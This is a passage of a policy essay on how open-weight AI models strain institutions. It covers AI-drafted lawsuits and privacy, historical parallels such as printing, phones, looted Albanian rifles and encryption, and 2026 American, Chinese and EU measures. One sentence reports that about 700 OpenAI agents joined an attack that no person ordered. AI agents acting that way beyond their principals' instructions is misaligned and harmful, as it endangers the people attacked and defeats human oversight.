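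The courts' total caseload has grown, but it has not come close to doubling. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that self-represented filings rose from an average of 4,152 per quarter before ChatGPT's release to 6,423 afterwards. But total civil filings rose by only 2.9%, and filings with lawyers fell slightly. In the office example, a 2.9% rise would use up about a quarter of the spare capacity. An office already receiving 990 cases a month would start to fall behind.

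Cases aren't yet taking measurably longer on average, according to Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*. Recent filings can make a court look faster than it is, because only the quick cases have finished. If half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen, for example, only the six-month cases filed nine months ago will have ended. Shah and Levy avoid this by comparing cases that they could follow for the same length of time, and they find that self-represented cases aren't ending any faster than before. The courts have apparently absorbed the extra work so far, but lawyers told Futurism that AI-written motions had raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands.

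AI probably explains much of the rise. The share of cases without lawyers grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT and by three points a year afterwards. It rose most where a plaintiff mainly has to tell a clear story, as in civil rights complaints, and hardly at all in patent cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 written before ChatGPT, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

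None of this proves that AI caused the rise, because everyone got ChatGPT at the same time, leaving no group without it for comparison. Cohen-Sasson also detected too little AI writing to account for the whole rise. The additional filings make up about 35% of the new total, but in the two categories he studied closely, only 13.9% of complaints written without a standard form showed signs of AI beyond what one would expect by chance. Some people may have asked a chatbot for advice and then written the complaint themselves, which a detector would miss. Others may have sued for reasons unrelated to AI.

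State courts handle over 90% of American civil cases, and usually charge about half the federal filing fee of $405. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers looked at civil suits filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026 and found signs of AI use in over a third of those that weren't about debt collection. This is evidence of how people now write lawsuits, but it doesn't establish how many of the suits exist because of AI.

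One overloaded institution can also overload another. In Vermont's federal district, self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all the new filings asked the court to make the immigration service decide delayed applications for green cards or citizenship. Guides on Reddit recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft's free Copilot, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it, and filing in Vermont because the court there was thought to be fast.

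If a lawyer would have charged $3,000 for such a petition, the total cost including the court fee has fallen from $3,405 to $555. Most of the remaining cost is a fee set by Congress. Congress could raise the fee to discourage filings, but that would also keep out poor people with good cases.

Officials can protect other procedures, such as public consultations, more easily. In 2017 the American communications regulator invited comments on its internet rules and received 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One student had sent over seven million of the fake comments with simple software. The regulator went ahead with its plan anyway. Officials can treat a million identical letters as one argument, but AI can make every letter different, so they would have to read more to find the new arguments.

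### Privacy and fast-forming groups

Hammond uses x-ray glasses to represent a loss of privacy, which is harder to count than lawsuits. He writes that AI can recognise people by their walk and work out what someone is typing from the sound. He also cites a claim that software can tell from a picture of a face whether someone is lying, with over 93% accuracy. The claim is doubtful, but even a detector that accurate would be dangerous to rely on. If a company used it on 10,000 employees and ten were lying, it would catch about nine of them and wrongly accuse about 700 honest people. An employer might act on those results without seeking the better evidence a court would want.

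Hammond expects most people to use AI decently, but he thinks a few who don't could change the rules for everybody, as when schools ban peanuts although fewer than 2% of Americans are allergic to them. Shops, offices and parks now rely mostly on visitors' goodwill. If anyone might be carrying a device that reads faces or steals passwords, the owners may start to search and monitor visitors as airports do. Visitors would then lose privacy to these checks as well as to the people using such devices.

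Officials would also see more of what people do. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. American regulators made Tesla recall it in 2022. Police usually ignore rolling stops by human drivers, but a regulator who can see every one may feel bound to enforce the law every time. Many laws are tolerable only because nobody applies them perfectly. But AI can also help people hide money behind complicated partnerships and false identities, so more powerful surveillance won't necessarily give the state a clearer view.

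AI could also help groups form and act before officials notice. Bullock and colleagues imagine organisations in which thousands of agents find members, bargain with them and coordinate their work. This could help tenants deal with a landlord, or help plotters recruit people who don't know what they are joining. The Vermont petitions are a mild example, since hundreds of strangers followed the same plan without joining anything. OpenAI's agents went much further in July, when about 700 of them joined an attack that no person had ordered. But human groups may not be able to organise as quickly, because people have to trust one another and may face arrest. There is much less evidence for this mechanism than for the rise in court filings.

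### Private services in place of public ones

Hammond's favourite example of a private service replacing a public arrangement is Uber replacing licensed taxis. Cities used to license taxi drivers because a passenger on the street couldn't tell a good driver from a bad one. Smartphones let Uber match riders with drivers, track the journey and collect ratings. According to the third part of the Foundation for American Innovation series, taxis' share of such trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years.

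He expects AI to do the same to much of government by the 2040s. Companies that inspect food and workplaces with AI would win more trust than official inspectors. Neighbourhoods would buy their own drones and cameras. As lawsuits overwhelmed the courts, businesses would take their disputes to private AI judges that could read all the evidence in an afternoon. The richest people would live behind checkpoints, and others would manage with what was left.

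He wrote this in 2023 as a scenario, and it remains mostly speculation. He placed the flood of lawsuits between 2032 and 2035, so the rise in filings has come early, though it hasn't yet overwhelmed the courts. There is less evidence that AI is replacing professionals. Cohen-Sasson found no clear sign that people were using AI instead of lawyers they would otherwise have hired. In civil rights cases, filings rose both with and without lawyers.

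Later events in the taxi example fit Hammond's argument less well. In 2018 New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers, regaining much of the control it had lost for a few years. A public body can do this if it keeps its legal powers and enough competent staff. It would be harder for a city whose wealthy residents had switched to private schools, policing and courts, because they would have little reason to pay for the public ones.

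### Adaptation and slow diffusion

Governments can use AI too. The American government listed over 1,000 uses in 2023, including forecasting crops and processing documents. In the office example, AI would only need to make the staff 80% faster to stop the backlog from growing. A court could have a model summarise fifty filings and point out which contain anything new.

But a faster tool helps only if the rest of the office can act on its results. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tested a model for finding fraudulent companies. The model flagged companies that inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the department acted against them slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. Similarly, judges have to read self-represented filings generously, and they still have to make the decision themselves, even with a summary.

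The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades. Developers have to turn a new ability into a reliable product, and then people have to reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings. If AI spreads at that speed, legislatures will have time to hire staff, change procedures and correct their mistakes.

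This is a good reply to Hammond's timetable and to the idea that companies will soon replace whole branches of government. It is a weaker reply to the concern that people will use AI to flood official procedures, because someone who wants to sue can start using a chatbot right away, while the court has to reorganise first. Slow diffusion through organisations could therefore make the imbalance worse, since individuals would change their behaviour years before the offices that have to deal with them.

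Some of the disruption is also welcome, since an institution isn't working well if it survives only because most people can't afford to use it. People whose immigration applications had stalled for years found a cheap way to demand an answer, and a critic might say that the immigration service caused the flood by being slow. American tax authorities have audited many poor families because their simple returns are easy for old software to check. Bullock and colleagues hope that better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich instead.

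Researchers disagree about whether the new lawsuits bring more justice. Levy told MLex that it is still "very, very, very rare" for someone without a lawyer to win. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that showed signs of AI use, compared with 53.6% of the others. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* interprets Shah and Levy's results more hopefully, as a hint that AI may be helping people reach court without a lawyer and perhaps win.

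A higher dismissal rate doesn't settle this. If AI led to 1,000 more complaints and judges dismissed 61.1% of them, 389 would remain, and some of the people who filed them might get settlements they would never have sought before. AI users may also have had weaker cases to begin with. But the 611 dismissed complaints would still take up judges', clerks' and defendants' time, and an honest claimant might wait longer because of them.

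### Which of these effects need open weights

The flood of lawsuits didn't depend on open weights. The tools named in these cases are Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude, which all run on their providers' machines. In principle, a provider could refuse to write a fiftieth motion in the same case, or could check every citation before producing a document. It has little reason to do so, because helping with a lawsuit is legitimate and the provider can't easily tell a crank from someone with a real grievance.

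Open weights would make any such limit easy to avoid. Drafting a complaint doesn't require the best model, and a small one like Muse Glimmer can produce pages of plausible text on a home computer. If courts want fewer hopeless filings, they will probably do better with rules of their own that work whichever model the person used, such as standard forms, page limits and orders against people who file repeatedly.

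Open weights matter more for privacy, because the provider of a closed model can refuse to identify a stranger from a photograph and can close the account of someone who keeps asking. Hammond points out that banning this technology from Apple's app store would have little effect once it was cheap and open source. But open weights would mainly add to spying by private individuals. An employer or a police force can usually buy what it needs from a company, so keeping weights closed would do little to protect people from either.

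Groups that want to organise also have much more reason to hold the weights if their members expect the government to read their messages or order the provider to cut them off. A tenants' association can usually manage with ordinary accounts. Holding the weights protects a group whether it is planning a massacre or a peaceful protest against a dictator. In the terms of the narrow corridor, open weights strengthen society against the state, including the groups within society that plan violence.

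Private services could replace public ones whether AI is sold through paid access or released as open weights, but different groups would gain power. A private court or school that relied on paid access would depend on a supplier that could raise the price or end the contract, as Cursor's customers learned. A few AI companies might then gain much of the power that governments had lost. With open weights, towns, churches and clubs could run their own services without those companies' permission, and it would be harder for anyone to hold them all to the same rules.

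## What happened when earlier sources of power spread

Hammond bases his fears for today's institutions partly on history. He compares AI to the printing press, which let ordinary people publish dissent and, in his view, helped cause the English Civil War. Mobile phones, looted army rifles and encryption software also gave many people abilities that only governments or large organisations used to have. Upheaval followed in some of these cases, but whether the new tool caused it is often hard to tell.

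### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg built his printing press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press, and the price of books fell by about 85% as presses spread and paper and ink improved. In 1517 Martin Luther attacked the Catholic Church's abuses, and by 1520 his works had sold over 300,000 copies. Over the following decades much of northern Europe left the Church.

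Rubin (2011), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether the printing press affected the spread of Protestantism. He recorded which cities had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. Printers preferred large cities with bishops and universities, and such cities had their own reasons to accept or resist Luther, so a simple comparison could mislead. Rubin adjusted for these characteristics and for each city's distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the main reformers worked.

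Cities might still have differed in unrecorded ways, such as literacy. Rubin addressed this by using each city's distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's associates kept the recipe for metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz, and nearby towns tended to get a press early whatever their religious leanings. If, after all the adjustments, those towns also turned Protestant more often, the press is a likely explanation. The table gives the estimated increase in a city's chance of being Protestant if it had an early press.

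| Year | With adjustments only | Also using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

Rubin thinks the adjusted figures are too low because the Church was one of the printers' best customers. It ordered prayer books, propaganda and even the indulgences that Luther attacked, so many presses went to towns where the Church was strong. That is plausible, but the larger figures are right only if distance from Mainz affected a town's religion through printing alone. If preachers and merchants carried the new ideas along the same routes, the larger figures would include some of their influence as well as that of the press. Distance from Mainz didn't predict how fast cities had been growing or whether they were independent, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. In the published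 version, Rubin (2014) claims an effect of at least 29 points by 1600.

Historians have argued about this for much longer. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin called it "ridiculous" to think of the Reformation as the child of the printing press. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that print was crucial in Luther's Germany but doubt that it was elsewhere. Rubin doesn't claim print was the only cause either. The Ottoman threat to central Europe, for example, pushed the emperor to make concessions to the Protestants.

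The change began slowly, then sped up. Two generations passed between Gutenberg's press and Luther's protest, but eventually 50 of the 65 imperial cities accepted the Reformation, at least for a time. City councils and princes gained the most, because they took the Church's property and began to appoint its preachers. When German peasants rebelled in 1524, the lords crushed them. A settlement in 1555 let each prince choose between the Catholic and Lutheran faiths for his territory, so the Church lost authority to many smaller rulers and, to a much lesser extent, to readers. Religious war returned in 1618 and killed millions before the peace of 1648.

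Gutenberg and his assistants had a monopoly on printing for only about a decade. After that, no central supplier could limit it. Books were expensive to transport, so they usually spread when printers in other towns made their own editions. A ruler could close the workshops in his own territory, but he couldn't stop printers outside it.

### Print and the English Civil War

In the first part of his Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond notes that the English Civil War came just as England's output of printed works was rising sharply. He writes that Parliament's legal controls on the press nearly collapsed in 1643, which helped Puritan radicals find one another and organise against the Church. Six years later Parliament's side executed the king. Hammond does, however, call the war's immediate causes "complex and manifold".

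The controls had broken down earlier. In July 1641 Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court that punished illegal printing, and in 1643 it tried to bring licensing back. A London bookseller, George Thomason, collected about 700 pamphlets from 1641 and nearly 2,000 from 1642, the year the fighting began. The surge in printing therefore came before the war, which helps Hammond's argument.

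But Parliament could abolish the court only because Charles I was already in trouble. He had tried to impose a new prayer book on Scotland, had lost to a Scottish army, and needed Parliament's money. In October 1641 a rebellion in Ireland made it urgent to settle who would command an army. In *The Causes of the English Civil War* (1990), the historian Conrad Russell stressed religious division, the king's lack of money, and the difficulty of ruling three kingdoms with different churches. On this view, free printing was partly a result of the political breakdown, though it may then have made compromise harder.

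Order returned in stages. Oliver Cromwell, a general, ruled for much of the 1650s, the monarchy came back in 1660, and Parliament restored press licensing in 1662. Licensing lapsed for good in 1695. English printers published far more in the eighteenth century than in the 1640s, and needed no licence to do it, but the country had no civil war on the scale of the earlier one, so cheap print can't have been enough by itself to destroy a government.

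### Phones, approval and violence

Mobile networks spread much faster than printing presses, so researchers can compare places just before and after the networks arrived. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) studied 3G, the generation of mobile network that made browsing the web on a phone practical. They combined data on 3G's expansion with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. They also used records of lightning strikes, because lightning damages equipment and slows network construction for reasons unrelated to politics.

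On average, people approved of their government less as 3G spread. This happened only where the internet was uncensored, and more strongly where the government censored newspapers and television. People seem to have learned about real misconduct. After journalists published the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G came to see their governments as more corrupt. In the few least corrupt countries, 3G raised approval. Guriev and colleagues also found that governing parties in Europe lost votes as 3G spread. Anti-establishment populist parties gained votes, but the rest of the opposition did not.

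This is good evidence that wider access to information can weaken incumbents within a decade. But elections are meant to let voters remove corrupt governments, so an incumbent's defeat isn't the collapse of an institution. The censorship result is less reassuring because it suggests that phones hurt open governments more than closed ones.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) argued in *Technology and Collective Action* that phones help rebels coordinate attacks, keep members from shirking, and spread news of government atrocities. They divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometres across and compared phone coverage in 2007 with deadly political violence in 2008. Only 3.3% of squares had any such violence. In an otherwise average square, coverage raised the chance of such violence from about 1% to 1.5% in their basic model and to nearly 4% in another.

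They checked this in two ways. The first used the quality of each country's regulation, which affects how quickly companies build networks. The second followed the same squares over three years and found that gaining coverage added about one percentage point. Both effects were in the same direction, but countries with better regulators may differ from their neighbours in many other ways.

A simpler explanation may be that journalists hear about attacks by phone. Suppose two districts each have 100 attacks, and the press reports 60 in the district with phone coverage and 40 in the one without. A researcher who relied on news reports would conclude that phones raised violence by half, even though they had no effect.

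Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested this in Afghanistan using military records of almost every insurgent attack. The international press was more likely to report attacks in places with phone coverage. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence when he used only the reported attacks, but the military records showed no effect. In the African data, he found that the apparent effect shrank for attacks that killed many people, which the press would probably hear about anyway. Hollenbach and Pierskalla, in *Replication Data for: A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias*, replied that they found no strong evidence that their result was "wholly" due to reporting. Reporting could still explain part of the result, so the size of the real effect is uncertain.

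In Iraq, phones may even have reduced violence. Pierskalla and Hollenbach describe a study by Jacob Shapiro and Weidmann that found fewer successful insurgent attacks where the mobile network expanded, apparently because American and Iraqi forces could listen to calls and residents could report insurgents more safely. Pierskalla and Hollenbach suggest that many African governments were less able to use phones this way. Whether phones strengthen rebels or the government might therefore depend on how capable the state is.

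A phone network is also more like paid access to AI than like open weights, because a central supplier can limit its use. In January 2011, the Egyptian government ordered companies to cut off most internet and mobile service during mass protests. President Hosni Mubarak still lost power two weeks later, so the ability to cut off service doesn't guarantee that a government survives.

### Albania's looted rifles

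In early 1997 several pyramid schemes collapsed in Albania, a poor country. People lost about $1.5 billion, or nearly $500 per inhabitant, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Albania (May 1997)*. Protests turned into riots, and crowds looted the army's depots. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Unburying guns from Albania’s past* reports that 549,775 weapons, about one for every six people, and 839 million pieces of ammunition were lost. *Weapons Collection Initiatives in South Eastern Europe* (Hvidemose, Istrefi and colleagues, 2009) gives 524,226 weapons, and Brown's *The Munitions Challenge in Albania* gives over 600,000.

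The government lost control of much of the south within weeks. By most estimates about 2,000 people died, some of them in accidents with guns and explosives. The same share of the American population would be over 200,000 people. The crisis began before the looting. People first lost their savings and their trust in the government, and then soldiers abandoned the depots. The weapons presumably made the violence much deadlier, but most Albanians had little reason to support the state even before they were armed.

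Order returned surprisingly quickly. On 28 March the UN Security Council authorised an Italian-led foreign force, which began to arrive on 15 April. Albania's governing party lost an election at the end of June, and the state had recovered much of its authority by late July.

By 2005 the Albanian authorities had collected about 223,000 of the looted guns, or 41%. Some collections offered communities development projects instead of paying individuals for their weapons. BICC, a German peace research institute, judged one of these schemes a success and thought it had avoided many of the problems of individual rewards. A smaller amnesty in 2017 brought in about 1,600 guns, and in 2021 police found 18 weapons caches in Tirana. An Albanian journalist told the Global Initiative that most gang killings since 1997 had involved looted guns, though there are no official figures.

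The guns also spread beyond Albania. GSDRC, a development research service, cites a 2005 estimate that about 200,000 illegal weapons remained in civilian hands. Roughly 200,000 had been collected, which would leave well over 100,000 others unaccounted for. Some went to the Kosovo Liberation Army, which was fighting Serbian forces by the following year, and IWPR's *Armed to the Teeth* reports that the looting sped up the spread of arms in Macedonia. Criminals and rebels gained most in the long run, although many ordinary people had taken a gun only because their neighbours had one.

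Albania's army was the central supplier of the weapons, and it could have limited their use only by guarding its depots. In that respect the looting resembles a theft of model weights. But the recovery is encouraging for supporters of open weights, because Albania restored a working government without first recovering the looted weapons. It could do so partly because its neighbours were intact and could send troops. If widely held AI overwhelmed many countries at once, there might be no country able to help the others.

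### The fear of strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the twentieth century, governments had the best methods largely to themselves. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Officials feared that criminals and terrorists would become impossible to monitor, and Louis Freeh, who directed the FBI from 1993, repeatedly told Congress that unbreakable encryption would cripple investigations.

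In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let government agencies decode them. The next year a researcher, Matt Blaze, found a way to defeat that feature, and hardly anyone bought the chip. The government also treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules, and generally let companies sell only weak versions abroad. Zimmermann's supporters printed PGP's code in books, which they could export legally, and people in Europe scanned it back into computers. The government dropped its investigation of Zimmermann in 1996 and lifted most of the export controls in 2000.

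The export controls were meant to keep foreigners from getting strong encryption, which gives its users a very large advantage over eavesdroppers. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra digit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Exports were usually limited to 40-digit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In 1995 a French student with a network of ordinary computers took eight days to break a message encrypted with a key of that length. The same search with 128 digits would have taken far longer than the age of the universe, yet the user would hardly notice the extra work.

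Law enforcement did not collapse when encryption software spread. From 2001 to 2011, US courts' annual wiretap reports recorded no case in which encryption kept officers from reading what they had intercepted. But this only partly tested that fear, because programs like PGP were awkward and little used. Encryption became a bigger obstacle when companies turned it on automatically, as Apple did for iPhone data in 2014 and WhatsApp for all its users' messages in 2016.

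Since then the police have lost some evidence to encryption, though officials have also exaggerated the problem. The FBI claimed that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. Investigators also found other ways to get evidence, including location records, informers and tools that unlock phones. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, a phone service popular with criminals. The FBI secretly ran a similar service, which led to more than 800 arrests. Banks, shops and their customers gained a great deal from encryption, as did dissidents and some criminals.

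No supplier could withdraw PGP after people had copied it. Still, most people get their encryption from a few companies that governments can pressure. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest protection for online backups after a secret government order. Anyone in Britain could still download PGP, so the order mainly reduced the privacy of people who relied on Apple. An order against the companies that host open-weight models would likewise mainly affect the people who rely on those companies.

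### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nobody can calculate from these cases how likely AI is to cause upheaval, because people remember presses and looted guns for the dramatic events that followed. Bicycles and pocket calculators also spread widely, but they didn't bring down a government. Dafoe (2015), writing about research on phones and conflict, warns that even a sound experiment is of little use in other settings without a theory of why the effect occurred. For AI, that means asking which features of each tool produced its effects and whether model weights share them.

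One difference between rifles and open-weight models is that models can be copied. An Albanian who gave his neighbour a rifle no longer had it, and every rifle the police melted down reduced the total. Someone who gives away a copy of Kimi K3 still has one, so no amnesty could exhaust the supply. The encryption program PGP is the closest parallel here, because people could copy it freely and export rules soon became pointless. But PGP mainly protected its users from others, so its spread did much less harm than the spread of a weapon that could be copied as easily would have done.

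The older tools also needed people to use them. Someone had to write the pamphlets that a press printed, and half a million rifles were dangerous only because so many Albanians were willing to pick them up. A rebel leader has to recruit followers who may refuse, argue or inform the police. AI agents can act by themselves, so they could replace some of those followers, much as Forethought fears they could replace a dictator's soldiers and officials. They would help less with work that still needs people, such as handling materials in a laboratory or holding a town.

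The need for hardware is a reason to expect slower change than these differences suggest. A rifle works as soon as someone loads it, and PGP ran on an ordinary home computer in 1991. The machines that run K3, like printing presses, are expensive and a government can find many of them, though smaller models don't need such machines. Owning more machines also brings more power, whereas a second rifle gave an Albanian little extra.

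AI models also lose their value faster than these older tools did. Albanian gangs were still using rifles from 1997 more than twenty years later, but a four-year-old model is badly outdated. This could make a bad release less dangerous over time if defenders get the newer models. But a society may also not have finished adapting to one model before the next arrives, whereas Europe had more than sixty years between Gutenberg's press and Luther's protest.

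## Restricting, delaying or hardening open weights

A government can try to stop or slow the spread of each new model instead of waiting for society to adapt to it. Open-weight models would then stay widely held only as long as governments tolerated it. Governments have done so so far, but none has yet faced a mass killing that investigators traced to a downloaded model. A government's response to such a killing would matter more than its policy in calmer times.

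### A few people who set the rules for everyone

Hammond's argument in the first Foundation for American Innovation essay rests on what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the minority rule, under which a small group that can't compromise sets the rule for a large group that can. School peanut bans work this way. If 2% of children are allergic, a class of 30 has a 45% chance of including at least one allergic child, and the others lose little by eating something else. Dangerous people have the same effect, except that nobody knows who they are, so guards have to search everyone.

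Hammond's main example is the US response to the attacks of 2001. Before then, airport security was almost invisible, and Americans could drive to Canada and back without a passport. After the hijackings, the anthrax letters and Richard Reid's attempt to set off a shoe bomb on a flight, the government tightened security at borders and airports, passed the Patriot Act and paid for new surveillance. American passengers were still taking off their shoes at checkpoints in 2025. Hammond thinks the country overreacted. He notes that the measures outlasted the fear and that officials have since used some of them against domestic threats.

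Cheap surveillance makes this more likely even if the danger stays the same. Suppose one theatre visitor in ten million would carry out an attack that did $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $10 per visitor, so it isn't worth paying guards $15 to search each one. It would be worth using AI cameras that could check each visitor for ten cents. Hammond thinks such cameras could make security unobtrusive again, but they would also make it cheaper for shops and parks to screen visitors as airports do.

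The minority rule has exceptions. Guns kill more than 40,000 Americans a year, mostly by suicide, yet they remain legal because owners value them and have the political power to keep them. Open-weight models have influential users too. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models. Businesses that depend on those models would resist a ban much harder than schoolchildren resist a ban on peanuts, though they might not succeed after a large attack.

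Bostrom argues that if a single person could destroy a city, a government would need preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough, and stepping in fast enough, to stop almost anyone before they finish. In his example, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software reviews the recordings and alerts an officer when someone seems to be building a weapon, and the police arrive within minutes. He doesn't recommend doing this now, and he warns that even building such a system and leaving it unused would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". But he thinks that if a technology were destructive and easy enough to use, preventive policing could be the only thing that works.

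Spreading the weights could bring a government closer to that point. While one company holds a dangerous model, officials can control it by watching that company. After publication, they can no longer control the file, so they have to watch the people who might use it or the things those people would need. How intrusive this becomes depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3 needs about 14 data-centre chips, which the police could look for without entering many homes. They couldn't do the same for a model that runs on a gaming card, and Epoch AI estimates that such models match the best of any kind within about a year. Controls on large machines might therefore give the government only a year or so before it had to choose between searching private computers and accepting the danger.

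Hammond's warning that advocates of open source could bring about the surveillance state they fear would then have come true. Officials could avoid this if every attack still needed an unusual material, because they could monitor its suppliers instead of computers. Good enough defences would make even that monitoring unnecessary. A surveillance state is most plausible if an attack needs only a small model and ordinary supplies.

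### What a government can still reach

K3's weights fit on one portable hard drive, and nobody has a list of who copied them. A government can still act against hosts, large collections of chips, future versions and businesses.

Orders to cloud companies and download sites would cut off most users of K3. A determined user could get the weights from a foreign site or a friend, but would still have to find machines to run them on.

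Large-scale computing is also hard to hide. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that serve such companies must also identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

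That limit would hinder training much more than use. If each chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second in practice, 750 H200s would need about two years to do the 2 × 10^25 calculations behind the largest Chinese models. The same number could run more than fifty copies of K3. The rule could still considerably slow the supply of new open models. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

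Stopping new versions makes existing copies less valuable as they age, but they remain just as dangerous and may even become more capable with further training. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues reported in *s1* that they had taken an open model Alibaba published the previous September and trained it on 1,000 worked examples in 26 minutes on 16 chips. The retrained model did better on competition mathematics than o1-preview, OpenAI's first model built for long reasoning. A government that allowed the original model in September might not have allowed the version people could make from it by February.

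Restrictions on business use would take models away from hospitals and security firms sooner than from criminals, so they could leave defenders worse off. Such restrictions make more sense as a way to reduce dependence on a foreign supplier, which is the aim of most American proposals.

### American, Chinese and European measures

By December 2026 Washington had acted against Chinese developers' supply of chips but hadn't restricted the models they publish. Its main safety measure was a voluntary testing framework, created under a June executive order, that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials finished the framework by 3 August without disclosing the text, the tests or a starting date. The next day they told companies that it would not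 apply to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework therefore leaves out the models that, unlike closed ones, nobody can switch off after release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might review an open model later if it made a leap in ability, which could be too late if the weights were already out.

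National cyber director Sean Cairncross defended the light approach at the time by saying that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Rules that list particular tests do become outdated quickly, but a rule requiring developers to let independent experts try to misuse a model before release would stay relevant longer.

Officials have considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying Axios, mentions cybersecurity warnings, limits on government purchases and the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that, as of mid-October, no Chinese open-weight developer had been put on the list over distillation. In November, officials were discussing a plan to make companies disclose the Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, would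 have to say on its website that Alibaba's Qwen powers its customer service, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Some people in Chinese laboratories fear stronger measures, and one told Nikkei Asia, as Singh reports, that American lawmakers might make it illegal to download and deploy their models.

Congress has also considered supporting American open models. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists the Open-Source AI Leadership Act as introduced on 27 August. The bill would have the Commerce Department look for obstacles to the adoption of American open models and help remove them. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries", covering censorship, security and help with weapons, and compare those models with American ones. A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September, according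 to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The sponsor's summary includes no ban on any model and no requirement for tests before release.

China has proposed going further. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), two ministries published a draft on 16 October that would require export licences for the weights of a model that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten in certain abilities. Technology that is already public through open-source release would be exempt, and new open-source releases might get automatic approval. Exporters had to start registering at once, although the list was still a draft when Akin wrote on 20 November.

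ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no published Chinese model had reached 10^26 calculations, but four, including K3, had at least two trillion weights. Because public technology is exempt, ChinaTalk sees a reason for developers to rush large models out before the rule is final. A developer could also keep a model just under two trillion weights. That would get harder for the largest companies if models keep growing. Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

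The commerce ministry says it wants to keep dangerous tools away from "non-state actors or malicious entities" while encouraging open source, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Its early decisions were permissive. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) cites a state-media account that both companies completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing within a week. But the draft controls would let the ministry refuse approval. They cover installing a restricted model on machines abroad, but not foreigners' paid access through apps and online services. If approval stopped being automatic, the controls would therefore push Chinese companies from publishing weights towards selling online access.

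The European Union already has binding duties for open-weight developers. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer has to evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Smaller models with an open licence are exempt from some paperwork, but models above the threshold have to meet these safety duties even if their licence is open. The largest Chinese models took about twice the threshold amount of computation to train. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would remove the model from European hosting services, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies. The Act doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing, so the Commission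 will often act after the weights have spread.

### Waiting before release

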